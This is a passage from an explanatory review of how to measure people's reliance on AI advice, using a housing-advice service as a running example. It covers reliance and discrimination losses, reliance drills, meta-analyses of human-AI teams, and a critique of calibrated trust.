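The first row shows why the first judgement matters. An adviser who already believed in the wrong notice period, and then read the same mistake in the AI's answer, counts as over-relying in the traditional view, although the AI didn't change her answer. The appropriateness view excludes her and uses two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who were initially wrong switch to right advice, and relative self-reliance is how often people who were initially right resist wrong advice. These rates are the most useful measures in the review for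 the housing service because they separate under-reliance from over-reliance.

In all three views, the quality of each decision depends on how it turned out, whereas Fok and Weld would judge it by what the adviser could expect beforehand.

### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Counting mistakes this way can lead to a contradiction. When people with AI advice do worse than the AI alone, it seems that they should have followed the advice more. Yet researchers who count the mistakes often find mainly cases of people accepting wrong advice, and conclude that they followed it too much. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) set out to resolve this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*.

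Guo and colleagues look at cases in which the person and the AI disagree, since following the AI makes no difference when they agree. They define four quantities:

- The reliance level is the share of disagreements in which the person ends up with the AI's answer.
- The rational baseline, $R_0$, is the score from the better of two fixed rules, always following the AI or always keeping one's own answer.
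- The rational benchmark, $R$, is the score of someone who makes the best possible choice in each case from the information available at the time. That person's reliance level is the appropriate one.
- The mis-reliant benchmark, $R_m$, is the best score anyone could get while following the AI exactly as often as the real person did.

If $B$ is the person's actual score, the two losses are:

$$\text{reliance loss}=\frac{R-R_m}{R-R_0}\qquad \text{discrimination loss}=\frac{R_m-B}{R-R_0}$$

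Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose the housing advisers write down their own answers first and then disagree with the AI in 100 cases. The AI is right in 80 of them and the advisers in 20.

| | AI right | Advisers right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisers follow the AI | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Advisers keep their own answer | 20 | 10 | 30 |
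| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The advisers end up right 60 + 10 = 70 times. Always following the AI would have made them right 80 times, which is the baseline. If the available information reveals who is right in each case, the benchmark is 100, and the appropriate reliance level is 80%.

The advisers' reliance level is only 70%. Someone who followed the AI 70 times and chose the cases perfectly would follow it in 70 of the 80 cases where it is right. They would keep their own answer in the other 30 and be right in 20 of those, for a total of 90 right answers. So under-reliance loses 100 − 90 = 10 right answers, and poor discrimination loses 90 − 70 = 20. Divided by the possible gain of 100 − 80 = 20, the losses are 0.5 and 1.0. Their sum exceeds 1, so the advisers did worse than the better fixed rule.

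These advisers under-rely on the system overall and still make ten wrong acceptances. A manager who noticed only those ten would wrongly warn them to trust the AI less. But telling them to trust it more would help only a little. If they followed the AI in ten more cases, picked at random from the 30 they now reject, they would reach the appropriate reliance level of 80% and be right about 73 times. That is still worse than following the AI every time. The advisers have some ability to tell when to follow the AI, since they would be right only 62 times if they followed it in 70 cases picked at random. The service would gain most by improving that ability.

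The benchmark of 100 is too high, because advisers can rarely tell for certain whether they or the AI is right. Suppose they know only whether a question concerns a lodger. The AI is right in five of the 20 disagreements about lodgers and in 75 of the other 80. The best rule is then for advisers to keep their own answers about lodgers and follow the AI otherwise, which gives 15 + 75 = 90 right answers. Measured against 90, the advisers lose about nine answers through under-reliance and 11 through poor discrimination. Even an adviser who followed the best rule would wrongly accept five of the AI's answers.

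Guo and colleagues calculate both kinds of benchmark when cases are too varied to repeat. They get an upper limit by treating each case as if its outcome had been predictable, and a lower one by grouping similar cases and finding the best choice for each group. A service should report both, since the upper limit tends to exaggerate how much advisers could improve.

They also reanalysed three published experiments. On the law school questions in Bansal and colleagues' study, people followed the AI somewhat too often, but this reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the lost performance came from following it on the wrong questions, so an explanation that only lowered their trust would hardly have helped. In a hotel-review experiment by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than people that even a perfect decision-maker could barely have beaten it, which made the experiment a poor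 test of teamwork.

The method assumes that the adviser chooses between two answers, but she may combine them or write a third. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have hardly begun to measure reliance on generative AI. The service can score each final answer it sends as right or wrong and count rewritten answers separately.

### Running the test when the right answer is seldom known

The test needs three records for each case: the adviser's first judgement, her final decision, and the right answer. The service can record the first two in its own software. To find the right answer, the service can check a random subset, plant errors, or wait for outcomes. These methods all have weaknesses, as does recording first judgements.

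In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before they saw the AI's. Recording that first answer is the only direct way to know what the AI changed, but it also changes how people behave. In the third experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered before seeing the AI's advice had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss than those who saw it at once. A service that records first answers only during the test may therefore measure better reliance than it gets in ordinary use. It can check for this by skipping the step in a random half of the cases and comparing the final answers.

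Using a random checked subset to measure reliance is slow. If an adviser gets 10% of questions wrong unaided and her errors are independent of the system's, the two disagree on about 13 answers in 100. The service's 50 random checks a month would contain about seven disagreements, so collecting 100 would take 15 months. It would be faster to record quick first answers to 380 random questions and look up only the 50 or so disagreements. But at three minutes each, the first answers alone would take 19 hours, and errors the adviser shares with the system would go unnoticed. The results also stay imprecise for a long time. For example, ten wrong acceptances in 20 chances give a rate of 50%, with a 95% interval from 30% to 70%.

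**Planted errors.** Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, propose planting mistakes in AI advice to see whether users catch them, as companies do when they send fake scam emails to their own staff. Whoever plants the error already knows the advice is wrong, so there is no wait to find out. But more realistic drills carry a greater risk that a mistake gets through. For the most dangerous jobs, they would therefore run drills only in a training environment. They also warn that staff may become anxious, start distrusting good advice, or switch to an AI tool that nobody monitors. At the rate in their example, where doctors get one altered email in every 1,000, the housing service would plant one error a month and learn almost nothing.

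An adviser who rejects every answer would also pass all of these drills, so the service should mix in answers it has confirmed to be right and count how many she rejects. Missing a planted error doesn't prove over-reliance, which Hunter and colleagues define as following advice on a problem one would have solved better alone. The adviser may not know the rule, which her first judgement would show. Hunter and colleagues outline an experiment to test whether drills reduce over-reliance but report no results.

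**Later outcomes.** The service can wait to see what happens to tenants, but it only learns the outcomes of answers it sent. If an adviser held an answer back, nobody finds out whether it would have caused harm. Ben-Michael and colleagues faced this problem with bail, because a judge who requires bail never sees what the defendant would have done if released without it. They solve it by randomly choosing which cases come with the AI's recommendation and keeping that choice hidden from the people affected.

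Suppose advisers skim 2,000 housing answers before sending them, and in a random half the system flags the answers it doubts. Without flags, the advisers hold back 50 answers, and 30 of those they send prove wrong. With flags, they hold back 70, and 15 of those they send prove wrong. Let $T$ be the unknown number of wrong answers in each half. Random assignment makes this number equal on average. Without flags, $T-30$ of the held answers were wrong, so the advisers mistakenly held back $50-(T-30)$ right ones. Adding the 30 wrong answers they sent gives $110-T$ mistakes. The same calculation with flags gives $100-T$, so the flags prevented about ten mistakes, whatever $T$ is.

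This test works only if outcomes show whether the AI was right. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) argues that researchers often use stand-ins for the outcome they care about, and that common assumptions about these stand-ins are unlikely to hold in practice. For example, a tenant can lose in court despite good advice, or win despite bad advice because the landlord's lawyer made a mistake.

For routine use, the service could record first judgements on a random set of answers and look up the disagreements, then plant errors to learn about the rarer cases where people accept a wrong answer. A person at home can keep a simpler record. Whenever they disagree with a chatbot about a fact, they note both answers and the one they used, and later look up which was right. If the chatbot was right in 16 of 20 disagreements and they followed it in only eight, they are probably second-guessing it too much on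 that kind of question.

### Whether people and AI do better together

The service should also compare the results of advisers using the system with those of the advisers alone and the system alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone by 0.23.

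The result depended on who was stronger. When the AI was better alone, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations compared with the AI. When the person was better, the pair beat both by 0.46. One study shows the contrast with the same kind of interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
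| Classifying birds in images | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves, and the figures are consistent with this. If the person's and the AI's errors were independent, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored about 88% on hotel reviews and 95% on birds. In both tasks that is roughly 14 points above the more accurate of the two working alone, but only the people classifying birds made use of this room to improve.

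A later synthesis covers generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) had AI agents find and read the studies, collecting 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, or 0.20 without outliers. The agents may have made mistakes, and the researchers checked only small samples by hand, but the agreement with the earlier analysis makes the overall pattern fairly convincing. The results varied widely between experiments, so the average can't predict the result for a particular service.

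The newer synthesis found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The older one included only three such experiments, too few to tell. Explanations were also associated with larger gains over people alone, though perhaps only because people agreed more often with a stronger AI. Vaccaro and colleagues call these comparisons exploratory because studies with a division of labour may have differed in other ways.

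The housing service is in the less favourable position, because its system gets 4% of answers wrong while an unaided adviser gets 10% wrong. An adviser who overrules the system from memory will probably make the results worse. Looking up the law is different, because it adds information that neither she nor the system had used. The service could also divide the work by topic, with advisers researching the lodger questions themselves and the system answering the common ones.

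### What a team's record proves about one case

Suppose the service finds that answers its advisers have reviewed are wrong only 3% of the time, less often than answers from the system or the advisers alone. Ferrario and colleagues call this result complementarity, and argue that it is evidence about the process that produces the answers. Measuring it requires knowing the right answers, and an adviser who already knew the right answer to a question wouldn't need the AI. So she can't use the record to decide whether to follow the system this time. But the record can give a tenant or a manager a reason to believe what the process produces, as one of the reliability indicators in computational reliabilism.

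Complementarity, where an adviser and a system together make fewer errors than either alone, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a reliable process. No adviser can improve on a perfect system, and an adviser who is wrong 45% of the time and a system that is wrong 40% of the time can do better together but still be wrong in 35% of cases. An overall gain may also hide worse results for one group, such as lodgers. Ferrario and colleagues want organisations to say what would trigger a new test, such as an update to the model.

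They also subtract the cost of achieving the gain:

$$\text{net gain}=\min(L_H,L_{AI})-L_{team}-\lambda c$$

Here the $L$ terms are the errors of the human, the AI and the team, $c$ is the cost of working together, and $\lambda$ is the improvement an organisation demands per unit of cost. Per 1,000 answers, the service's gain is 40 − 30 = 10 errors. If an error costs a tenant £100 and an hour of staff time costs £12, the service should demand at least 0.12 fewer errors per hour of review. The review is worthwhile if it takes less than about 83 hours. Ferrario and colleagues give the example of a forensic examiner who compares voices with the help of a reliable tool. Working with the tool improves her results only slightly, and every extra round takes scarce time and has to withstand cross-examination, so the laboratory sensibly doesn't aim for that improvement.

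### Whether calibrated trust is the right goal

All these tests assume that a decision is good if people rely on the right source. In *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, Benk and Sokol (2026) question this with the story of a hiker who reaches a fork in fog as a storm approaches. An AI tool recommends the left path because it is shorter, and it is. The hiker takes it, finds no shelter from the rain, slips and suffers a head injury. The tool was right and the hiker followed it, so the reliance was appropriate by the usual measures. But the hiker could also have waited, turned back or called someone more experienced, and a test of trust in the tool does not cover those options.

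Benk and Sokol distinguish small-world problems, in which the possible states and consequences are known, from large-world problems, in which they are not. Calibrating trust requires a correct answer to compare the advice with, a stable standard, and a fixed set of goals and options. Large-world problems often lack all three, and the AI may change what the user wants. Researchers who study them therefore tend to turn them into small-world problems, for instance by asking participants only whether to accept a recommendation. Benk and Sokol want AI to also help people choose a strategy and work out what they are deciding.

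One reply is that the field only needs better definitions, like those of Guo and colleagues. Benk and Sokol answer that this framework works only once someone has decided what the options are and what each outcome is worth. They are right, and the worked example with 100 disagreements depends on those decisions. But Hullman and colleagues argued in 2025 that a study that doesn't define what outcomes are worth can describe what people do but can't rigorously show that they did it wrong. This is a serious problem for the critics, who want to judge how people decide but offer no way to measure it. They admit that few people would call the hiker's choice a success after the injury, however sound the reasoning.

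A better reply is that trust should match a system's reliability for the task at hand. The hiker's trust was badly calibrated because the tool was reliable about distance, but the hiker relied on it for safety. This reply preserves the idea of calibrated trust, but the tests would still miss the problem, because checking the tool's distances could not reveal that the hiker was asking the wrong question.

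Benk and Sokol accept that calibrating trust is useful for well-defined problems, and many of the housing service's questions are well defined. For example, an answer about a notice period is either right or wrong. Whether to accept a landlord's offer of money to leave is less well defined, because it depends on where the tenant could live next and how much a court case would wear them down. The service can still test how advisers rely on the facts in an AI answer to that question, such as the rules on deposits. For the rest, a second adviser who doesn't know how the case ended can read the file and judge whether anyone asked the tenant what they wanted.
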